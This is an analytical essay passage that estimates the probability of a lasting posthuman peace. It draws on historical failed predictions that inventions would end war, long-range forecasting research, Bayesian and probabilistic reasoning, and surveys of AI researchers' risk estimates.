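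Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a future contains one life of terrible suffering for every thousand happy lives. If each terrible life is as bad as ten happy lives are good, that future is very good. If each is as bad as 10,000 happy lives are good, it is much worse than a future with no lives at all. People who hold either view would call the future good if the ratio fell to one in a million, but someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would not.

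Philosophers can argue about such values by examining their implications, which are uncomfortable for both sides. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has pointed out that if enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, a paradise could be worse than a world where huge numbers of people suffer terribly and an even larger number have lives barely worth living. If happiness can never outweigh extreme suffering, a galaxy of joyful people with a single tortured child would be worse than an empty one.

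Rozendal (2019) observes that uncertainty about such moral views makes even a single possible future hard to value (*Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*). Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with two policies. The cautious policy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious policy has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table uses their illustrative values for three moral views, with eutopia worth 1, extinction worth 0 and dystopia taken to be the worst feasible future.

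| Moral view | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of dystopia | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | about −1,000 |

The probabilities are the same in every row, but the ambitious policy is much better than the cautious one on the first view, slightly worse on the second, and catastrophic on the third. Someone unsure which view is right cannot simply average the scores, because the views have no common unit of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill try several ways of creating one, and which policy comes out best depends on the method.

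## Checking how earlier long-range predictions turned out

For well over a century, people have predicted that some invention, or the growth of trade, would end war. The time by which most of these predictions should have come true passed long ago. We can therefore use them to check how well people have judged this sort of question before, though not to learn what posthumans would do.

### Inventions that promised to end war

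In 1857, in the first volume of his *History of Civilization in England*, Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that war was clearly declining in Europe. He gave three reasons. Gunpowder had made fighting a specialist's job, which left everyone else free for peaceful work. Economists had shown that a nation gains when its neighbours get richer. Steamships and railways were bringing foreigners together, and he thought people who knew one another would be less inclined to fight. The Crimean War had ended only the year before, but Buckle blamed it on Russia and Turkey, which he considered the most barbarous monarchies left in Europe. Over the next fourteen years, France fought Austria, Prussia fought Austria, and France fought Prussia, and all three countries used railways to move their troops.

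When engineers laid the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick declared in *The Story of the Telegraph* that it was "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". Three years later the American Civil War began, although the United States had thousands of miles of telegraph wire. President James Buchanan had been more careful, telling Queen Victoria only that he hoped the cable would be a bond of perpetual peace between their two countries. Britain and the United States have not fought a war since, but the cable explains little of this because it failed after about three weeks. The two countries came close to war in 1861, when no transatlantic cable was working, and some historians think the slow post helped prevent it by giving both sides time to calm down.

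The peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner recalled her friend Alfred Nobel telling her in 1892 that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. In her account, he said that civilised nations would probably disband their troops once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. She published this in her memoirs thirteen years after he died. Many collections of quotations have him saying that his dynamite would lead to peace sooner than a thousand world conventions, but they usually give no source.

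Alfred Nobel predicted that civilized nations would disband their armies once two armies could destroy each other in a second. Dynamite never made that possible, but nuclear weapons more or less did. The great powers have since avoided a war on the scale of the world wars, but none has disbanded its army, so Nobel was perhaps half right. He was not very sure of the prediction himself. In 1893 he wrote to the peace activist Bertha von Suttner that the world would fall back into barbarism if nobody reformed the international system within thirty years.

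Norman Angell has the worst reputation of these writers and deserves it least. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist argued that conquest was no longer profitable. A modern country's wealth depended on credit and trade, which an invader would wreck by seizing them, so even the winner would lose. People still cite the book as having claimed that a European war was impossible shortly before one broke out, but in 1911 Angell protested that he had never said this and thought war "extremely likely". He hoped that governments would avoid war once they understood his argument. The First World War fits his claim about costs quite well.

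David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, did make the forecast that people attribute to Angell. He wrote in 1913 that the great European war would never come, because the bankers would not find the money for it. The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi told *Technical World Magazine* in 1912 that wireless would make war impossible because it would make war ridiculous. Within two years, navies were using wireless to direct their fleets.

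The most instructive case is Ivan Bloch, a Polish financier who published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. He predicted that modern rifles and artillery would drive armies into trenches, and that a war between great powers would become a long stalemate ending in bankruptcy and revolution. He was right about nearly all of this. He also concluded that war had become impossible except as an act of suicide, but governments went to war sixteen years later. Bloch understood the technology far better than the generals did, but this did not help him predict what governments would do. Someone who expects posthumans to be too clever to fight a ruinous war is making the same inference. Fearon's work on bargaining explains why it can fail even when everyone knows how destructive the war would be.

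These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Writers collect such quotations because the forecasts failed badly, and they rarely compile the dull predictions that came true. The failures also overlap, since the First World War proved both Jordan and Marconi wrong. A list of failed forecasts from before 1914 therefore partly reflects how one event surprised several people.

### Predictions of plenty and predictions of doom

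Optimists have done better on prosperity. In 1930, at the start of the Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now roughly five times its 1930 level, even though Keynes had assumed there would be no important wars or population growth, and there were both. He also expected people to work about fifteen hours a week because they would have little left to want, but full-time workers still work more than twice that. Keynes predicted output well but misjudged how people would choose to live, which matters more for a forecast about posthuman society.

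Pessimistic predictions have failed too. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed several million people that decade, far fewer than he predicted. He was especially pessimistic about India, which has since nearly tripled its population and become the world's largest rice exporter. He had underestimated new varieties of wheat and rice that farmers were already planting when he wrote.

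In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in 1990, after inflation. All five were cheaper, and Ehrlich paid up. Both sides had agreed on clear terms and a date, but one correct forecast can still be luck. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most of the ten-year periods since 1900.

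In December 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if governments failed to restrict nuclear arms, some nuclear bombs would be going off within ten years at the most. He called disaster in that case a certainty, though people usually quote his prediction without the condition. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, so his defenders can say that the condition no longer held. That defence is generous, since the arms race went on for another quarter of a century. Snow was right that China would have the bomb within six years, but wrong to be certain of disaster.

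People can only look back on forecasts of human extinction that failed, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to record it. The same is true to a lesser extent of forecasts of nuclear war. People would see a perfect record of survival whether the danger had been tiny or they had been lucky, so that record does not show that predictions of doom always fail.

### Scoring the 2002 report

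Roco and Bainbridge's 2002 report on converging technologies makes bolder claims about the near future than about world peace. Its summary lists twenty benefits that the technologies could bring within 10 to 20 years, though most of the entries use "will". The 20-year deadline passed in 2022. Many of the entries are too vague to score, such as a "vastly improved awareness" among average people of the forces operating on their lives. The table covers eight that are more definite.

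| Prediction | What exists in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fast links between brains and machines transform factory work and control cars | Implants let a small number of paralysed people operate computers | Wrong |
| Wearable sensors inform everyone about their health, pollutants and local businesses | Watches that track the heart are common and phones list nearby shops, but few people carry pollution sensors | Mostly right |
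| Anyone, anywhere, has instant access to the information they need | About three-quarters of the world's people are online | Mostly right |
| People work together across barriers of language and distance | Video calls and machine translation are cheap and widespread | Right |
| Human bodies become easier to repair and more resistant to ageing | Surgery and drugs have improved, but doctors have no proven treatment for ageing itself | Mostly wrong |
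| Armies get capable uncrewed vehicles and "invulnerable" data networks | Drones are central to the war in Ukraine, and hackers still break into government networks | Right on vehicles, wrong on networks |
| Control over genetics improves welfare, and a wide consensus forms on its ethics | Doctors can treat sickle cell disease by editing genes, but countries disagree about editing embryos | Half right |
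| Efficient rockets, robot-built bases and profitable mining open up space | Reusable rockets have cut launch costs, but there are no bases on other worlds and no mines | Mostly wrong |

A stricter judge would fail nearly all of these predictions, because each entry combines several claims and some part is usually false. The successes mostly involve moving and processing information, while the failures mostly involve getting people to agree or changing bodies and brains, as producing posthumans would require. The clearest success among the military predictions, the uncrewed vehicle, has made it cheaper to wage war.

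Kurzweil rated 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially" correct, for a total of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to rate 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated fewer than half as true or weakly true, according to results published in 2013. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, volunteers judged more than half plainly false. In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu, who graded much more harshly, gave Kurzweil 7%.

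One of the misses was about prosperity. Kurzweil predicted continuous economic expansion in the ten years to 2009, apart from occasional corrections, but the decade ended in the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. He could call that a correction, so forecasts need to define their terms. These scores don't come from a random sample of technology forecasters. But both sets of predictions come from the same author and the same book, so the drop in scores between those for 2009 and those for 2019 is what one would expect if prediction gets harder further ahead.

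### What systematic studies have found

Anecdotes can support either side, so researchers have looked for large sets of old forecasts to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined forecasts of ten years or more to decide how far his employer, Open Philanthropy, should rely on its own, and reported that he had learned little from them. Some were precise. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, about 10 too high. Others were too vague to score without first deciding what they meant, such as the 1964 prediction that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

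Besides wording their predictions vaguely, forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a poor one for someone who gave each 90%. Forecasts usually couldn't be compared with a simple rule, such as extending the trend, so a forecaster could look good by choosing easy questions. Hardly anyone had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts and found that difficult to learn from too. The popular form of the optimists' claim about posthumans has nearly all of these faults.

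The best evidence so far comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from professionals in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored these forecasts at 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years they estimated how likely countries were to openly become nuclear powers. In 1997 they also estimated how likely countries were to see their borders change or lose territory to a secession. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known causes, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of being right.

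They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives 90% to something that doesn't scores 0.81. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. These are the average scores for the 25-year forecasts:

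| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Giving every case the average rate | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The third column is hard to beat because it uses the true rate of change over the period, which no one could have known beforehand. Specialists on nuclear weapons beat it by a wide margin. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the cases where a country acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to the rest. Specialists on borders did no better than specialists from other fields, and gave only a 37% chance to the changes that happened. So some long-range political forecasting is possible, and expertise helps with some subjects but not others.

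*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* assesses the same forecasts by another measure, the chance that a forecaster ranked a case where change occurred above one where it did not. For 25-year nuclear forecasts, this was 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists. Scores that high suggest that the questions were fairly easy, the forecasters were unusually good, or both. Tetlock and colleagues attribute their result to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The nuclear result is also based on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

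Forecasts were less accurate over longer horizons, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. If the error kept growing linearly, which is only a crude guess, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% to every question once the horizon reached about 45 years, and nuclear forecasts once it reached about 110. Even the weak version of the posthuman claim covers a century that has not yet begun, and the strong version covers a thousand years, forty times the longest horizon Tetlock has been able to score.

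They also found that people who saw a sizeable risk in the first five years tended to raise their estimates for 10 and 25 years by less than repeated risk implies. Earlier research had also found that people underestimate how quickly risk adds up. This matters for predictions of lasting peace, because anyone who judges a thousand years by how safe a single decade feels is likely to be much too optimistic.

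In 1997 the forecasters also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists on nuclear weapons | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No nuclear war had broken out by 2022, so the specialists have the better score to date. But the two groups nearly agree about the full century, which won't be over until 2097, and a nuclear war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists 0.85 and the others 0.73 (lower is better). We also can't tell from the peaceful outcome how high the risk was. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the yearly risk could have been 5%, which would have given the world about a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years unharmed, or it could have been a billion times smaller. If the specialists'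 estimate of 40% per century were right and the risk never changed, the chance of a thousand years without nuclear weapons being used would be about 0.6%.

More recent work covers shorter periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Tetlock, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions. In 2025 it scored the questions that could be answered by then. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on these questions and how much danger they saw in the coming century, so a good short-term record is little help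 in deciding whose long-term view to trust.

Other forecasts will take longer to judge. For *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked 20 professional forecasters and the public how measures of technology, development and social progress would change over the next hundred years. These forecasts can eventually be scored because the measures are well defined, but nearly everyone now debating posthumans will be dead by the end of that period unless treatments for ageing greatly extend lifespans.

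### Does any of this apply to posthumans?

A critic can dismiss the whole record of past predictions by arguing that nothing in it resembles the arrival of posthumans. The philosopher David Roden develops the most thorough version of this view in *Posthuman Life* (2014). He uses the term "Wide Human" for the network of people together with the tools, institutions and domesticated animals that serve human purposes. He would call a future being posthuman if it descended from part of this network through technological change but could live and pursue its own ends outside it. Roden calls this account of how posthumans would differ from humans the disconnection thesis.

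Roden defines posthumans by their independence and Bostrom by their capacities, so a being can be posthuman under one definition but not the other. A healthy 300-year-old who votes and pays into a pension is posthuman for Bostrom but not for Roden. A colony of self-repairing machines that had escaped human control might be posthuman for Roden even if none of them could outthink a person. This matters because Roden's posthumans have, by definition, left the setting in which people gathered all their evidence about war, trade and government.

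He also argues that no known principle guarantees that posthumans would think or experience the world in ways humans could understand. If so, people may be unable to find out what posthumans would be like, or how good their lives would be, without making or becoming them. Posthumans need not be strange, but reasoning alone can't rule out that possibility.

In a footnote to *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković writes more bluntly of the "total and abject failure" of induction, reasoning from past cases to future ones, when people apply it to transformative technologies and above all to postbiological evolution. He gives no argument there and cites only a paper then in preparation. He attaches the footnote to his prediction that postbiological civilisations would be more peaceful, which rests on the evolutionary origins of aggression. Biologists learned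 about those origins by studying animals and people, so if past observation were useless here, his case for peace would fail too.

Induction can work even for transformative technology. Keynes extended a trend and got output about right, although antibiotics, computers and nuclear power arrived in the meantime. Bloch predicted the trenches of 1914 from the effects of rifles in earlier wars. Neither could foresee how people would respond, and with posthumans we don't even know what the people would be like.

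Optimists and pessimists both rely on the past, so both should be less confident if it is a poor guide. Suppose an optimist concludes from history that a posthuman future has a 95% chance of getting through its first century without a great-power war, and a pessimist concludes that the chance is 5%. Both then accept that the historical pattern has only an even chance of carrying over, and that if it doesn't, their estimate would be 50%. The optimist should come down to about 73% and the pessimist go up to about 28%. Torres's scenario of endless war between alien species depends on assumptions about their fear and mistrust just as much as Pearce's scenario of happy descendants depends on assumptions about their goodwill.

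Falling back on 50% when you have no idea of the answer is reasonable only for a single simple question. This prediction combines peace, shared wealth and permanence. Someone with no idea about any of them might give peace an even chance, shared wealth an even chance if there is peace, and permanence an even chance if there are both. They would then give the combination a 12.5% chance.

People who accept that history is relevant still have to choose a reference class. Steam travel, the telegraph, high explosives and wireless all failed to end war. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success next time as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. With no successes in four trials, that gives one in six, or 17%. If nuclear weapons count as a success, because great powers have avoided all-out war since they appeared,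 the figure rises to two in seven, or 29%. If the telegraph, explosives and wireless also count as a single failure, because the First World War refuted all three predictions of peace, it rises to 40%. The estimate more than doubles depending on how one groups the same history. A different class, such as meetings between a powerful society and a much weaker one, would suggest a much worse outcome.

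The objection from novelty is weaker for the first years of a posthuman future than for the later period, which would include most of a thousand-year peace. The first people with greatly enhanced capacities would presumably grow up in existing countries, among unenhanced relatives, under governments that already have nuclear weapons. What historians and economists know about humans should be a fair guide to those years. That knowledge would become less reliable as posthumans changed themselves and their institutions, and it might not apply at all to beings that had disconnected in Roden's sense.

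## Setting a probability on the claim

Past inventions that people expected to end war give a starting estimate of between 17% and 40% for peace alone, depending on how one groups them. A probability for the whole claim also needs estimates for the arrival of a posthuman future, shared wealth and permanence, and a way of combining them that doesn't distort the result.

### Two worked examples

The figures below are illustrative estimates by an imaginary optimist and an imaginary sceptic. Each is the probability of an outcome given the outcomes listed above it, so the figure for peace is the chance of peace once posthumans have arrived. Arrival means that posthumans come to exist without an existential catastrophe beforehand.

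| | Optimist | Sceptic | Optimist's total with the sceptic's figure in this row | Sceptic's total with the optimist's figure in this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival without catastrophe | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% | 1.9% |
| Peace | 0.8 | 0.3 | 17% | 3.2% |
| Shared prosperity | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20% | 2.7% |
| Lasting | 0.8 | 0.2 | 12% | 4.8% |

The optimist's total is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 46%, and the sceptic's is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 1.2%. For the conditional claim, which leaves out arrival, they get 58% and 2.4%. The optimist's total is 38 times the sceptic's, although their estimates for any single part differ by at most a factor of four.

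The disagreement about permanence affects the result most. If the optimist adopted only the sceptic's estimate for permanence, the optimist's result would fall from 46% to 12%. Adopting only the sceptic's estimate for arrival would lower it to 29%. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the effect of each disagreement depends on the ratio between the two estimates, not the difference. The optimist and sceptic differ by 0.5 on both peace and shared prosperity, but peace has more effect because its ratio is larger (2.7 against 2.25).

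Multiplying the figures also shows how likely each person thinks each kind of failure is. Out of 100 posthuman futures, the sceptic expects 70 to be violent, 18 to be peaceful but leave many people poor, about 10 to achieve peace and shared wealth but lose them, and about 2 to succeed. For the same four outcomes, the optimist expects 20, 8, 14 and 58. A sceptic who thinks 70 violent futures is too many has a reason to raise the 0.3 probability of peace.

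The figures for "lasting" mean little without a time span. Over a thousand years, the sceptic's 0.2 corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.16%, less than a third of the 0.56% implied by Clauset's model for wars as deadly as the Second World War. This sceptic therefore expects posthumans to be considerably safer than the historical record suggests. Over a single century, the same 0.2 corresponds to 1.6% a year, nearly three times the historical figure. The optimist's 0.8 over a thousand years would require a risk of about 0.02% a year.

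### When the parts affect one another

A singleton shows what can go wrong when people multiply separate estimates of linked parts. It could prevent wars and defend its own rule, which would make both peace and permanence more likely. But nobody outside it could force it to share its wealth. Here is an invented example in which a singleton has a 50% chance of forming:

| | With a singleton | Without one | Average |
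|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Shared prosperity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Lasting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 24.3% | 2.4% | 13.4% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 14.6%, close to the correct 13.4%, but only because two errors nearly cancel. For peace and permanence alone, multiplying gives 32.5%, below the correct 42.5%, because worlds that have one tend to have the other. Multiplying by the average chance of shared wealth then errs in the other direction, because the worlds most likely to stay peaceful are the least likely to share. If a singleton were as likely to share as anyone else, with a chance of 0.6, the correct answer would be 25.5%, but multiplying the averages would give 19.5%.

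The remedy is to calculate the probability of the whole chain within each scenario, then average the results, weighting each by its scenario's probability. This requires an estimate of how likely a singleton is, and people disagree about that too.

### Dividing a claim until it looks impossible

A claim can also look less likely simply because someone has broken it into more steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%. Splitting the same claim into twenty steps at 80% each gives about 1%.

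In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each gave him about a 2% chance overall. Trump's win can't by itself show that 2% was wrong, but the reasoning had a clear flaw. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is popular and hard to beat, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He adds that people rarely give any step a probability close to 100%, even when the earlier steps have made it nearly certain, and that they overlook ways of reaching the result that skip some steps.

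A critic could likewise divide peace, which an optimist puts at 80%, into no war between posthuman states, no civil war, no war against unenhanced humans and no war started by machines. If each gets 80%, the probability of peace falls to 41%. For the total to stay at 80%, each would need about 95%.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by listing ways for peace to fail. Ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of ending peace, would leave a 35% chance that it lasts. Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome more likely when they consider its parts one by one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students attributed 58% of American deaths to natural causes, but when they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

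Arguments about the future tend to have several steps. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The typical argument had four to seven premises, and about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. If an argument has five independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

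That 33% is only the chance that the argument works. Its conclusion could still be true for other reasons, and some arguments offer several routes to their conclusion. Koçak and colleagues found that the AI researcher Yann LeCun used three parallel routes to conclude that catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a single chain to argue that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. A route that needs four premises, each 80% likely, has a 41% chance of working. With three such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one works is 79%.

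Splitting the posthuman claim into four parts is probably safe, since each part can fail even if the earlier ones hold. It also helps to estimate the probability of the whole claim directly. Someone who would have guessed 20% at first but gets 2.4% by multiplying the parts should check both figures for mistakes.

### How much the long peace can prove

Many people give peace a high probability because of the long peace. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much difference this should make. It uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

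odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The evidence that something made large wars rarer after 1940 is a 64-year spell with no more than five of them. Clauset found at least one such spell in 62% of his simulated histories, all of which assumed that nothing had changed. Even if a real change were certain to produce such a spell, the spell would be only 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6, times as likely with a change as without one. A reader who was 30% confident of a change before seeing this evidence could therefore become at most 41% confident.

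The evidence would be stronger if someone had named 1940–2003 in advance, because luck is less likely to produce a lull in those particular years. The 24 large wars from 1823 to 2003 work out at about 8.5 per 64 years. If wars start at random at a constant rate, the chance of exactly k wars when the expected number is m is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Setting m to 8.5 and adding up the results for k from 0 to 5 gives about 15%. The largest possible factor is then 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.6, four times as large as before.

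Someone making the prediction in 1940 would have known only the earlier rate, 19 large wars in 117 years, and so would have expected 10.4 in the next 64 years.

| Quiet spell | Chance of it if nothing changed | Largest possible factor | 30% confidence in a change could rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time in 1823–2003 | 62% | 1.6 | 41% |
| In 1940–2003, at the rate for the whole period | 15% | 6.6 | 74% |
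| In 1940–2003, at the rate before 1940 | 5% | 19 | 89% |

The bottom row flatters the optimist, because the rate before 1940 includes the exceptionally violent years from 1914.

All three factors are upper limits, since a real change would not guarantee a quiet spell. For the years from 1940, we can be more exact by using the actual number of large wars, five, instead of "five or fewer". Even at the best-fitting rate, one every 12.8 years, exactly five wars would occur only about 18% of the time, compared with about 8% at the rate for the whole period and about 3% at the rate before 1940. The factors then fall to roughly 2.3 and 5.7, which would raise 30% confidence to 50% or 71%.

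The right row depends on why a person picked 1940. Anyone who chose it after noticing the peace should use the top row, while someone who already expected nuclear weapons to prevent large wars can use one of the larger factors. The other statistical studies of the long peace mostly analyse the same wars, so they can't each count as a full additional factor.

All this concerns only whether the pattern of war changed among humans. Suppose the chance of peace among posthumans is 60% if the pattern changed and 20% if it didn't. With 30% confidence that it changed, the overall chance of peace is 32%. With 41% confidence, the chance is 36%, and with 74%, it is 50%. On these assumptions, the long peace raises the chance of peace among posthumans by about 4 to 18 percentage points, and by less if one doubts that whatever restrained humans would restrain posthumans.

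### What experts have estimated

No major survey has asked how likely posthuman peace and prosperity are. The closest question comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. The group asks them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

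Researchers' median probability for an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while their median for an "extremely bad" one was 5% both times. In the 2023 survey, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

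An older survey, described by Müller and Bostrom (2025) in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used almost the same five categories and collected answers from 170 people in 2012 and 2013. On average, they put 24% on "extremely good" and 18% on "extremely bad". Participants at conferences on human-level AI gave 28% and 24%, while a sample from the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave 20% and 8%.

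These figures can't be used as the probability of the posthuman claim. They are conditional on powerful AI, not posthumans, and an "extremely good" outcome doesn't require universal peace or have to last for any particular length of time. A researcher might call a future extremely good even if it had a few small wars, or call a peaceful and rich one merely "on balance good". The figures are most useful as a warning to anyone who is very confident. If most specialists put the chance of an extremely good outcome well under 50%, a person who gives the more demanding posthuman claim 90% needs to know something those specialists don't.

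The latest round dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports answers to a different question, the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

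Even the choice of average matters. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) called the 2023 figure of 5% the mean, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 5% was the median and the mean was 16.2%. The 2026 study also put nearly the same question to the audience at a public event at Harvard, and their median answer was around 50%. People who choose to spend an evening on the subject evidently give very different answers from AI researchers in general.

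Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. Correcting for that would lower the share who put the risk at 10% or more from 40% to about 20% in the 2023 round, and from 51% to about 26% in the 2024 round. A large minority would still take the danger seriously.

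Wording can have an even bigger effect. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The even-chance date for machines being able to automate every occupation, which sounds almost the same, was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so nobody can check which answer deserves more trust.

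Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, which concerns the first link in the chain. He attributes most of that risk to AI that doesn't share human goals, which he puts at one in ten. He puts engineered pandemics at one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. He warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

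If the chance of catastrophe is one in six, as Ord estimates, the chance that posthumans arrive within the century without one is at most 83%. For the optimist's 0.8 to be right, posthumans would have to be 96% likely to appear if humanity avoids catastrophe. If the risk were three times Ord's estimate, 0.8 would be impossible and the sceptic's 0.5 would be the maximum. A longer deadline would allow more time for posthumans to arrive, but also for catastrophes to happen.

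### Is an exact number justified?

When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors put it at 60–80% and others thought it was low. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a third group said people know far too little to give any estimate, an answer some philosophers would defend.

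Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly change the timing of many later events, and this affects which children people conceive. One of those children might become a tyrant. But not helping could also lead to a tyrant's birth, and you have no reason to think either more likely, so the possibilities cancel. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and thought it harmless. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For instance, saving children from malaria may change the size of a country's population, with good and bad effects that could last for centuries.

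The posthuman claim looks like a case of complex cluelessness, where there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Better minds might settle disputes or build better weapons. A singleton, a single power in control of the world, might end war or make tyranny permanent. The arguments on each side aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that evidence of this kind may justify only a set of probabilities rather than a single one. If so, someone who cares impartially about all future people may not even be able to say whether giving to a charity that prevents malaria is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children, because the answer depends on which probability in the set they use.

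For the conditional claim, a person might treat every probability from the sceptic's 2.4% to the optimist's 58% as reasonable. A ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would then be worth buying for $2 and worth selling for $60. At $30, this person would be free to buy, sell or do neither, while someone who set the probability at exactly 40% would buy.

The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that people with sets of probabilities can turn down free money. For example, someone might be offered a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, then a second bet with the results reversed. Taking both gains $5 whatever happens. But a person whose probabilities range from 10% to 80% might refuse the first because the claim could be likely, and the second because it could be unlikely. Defenders answer that such a person should judge the two bets together. That works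 when both are known from the start, but people often face one choice without knowing the next.

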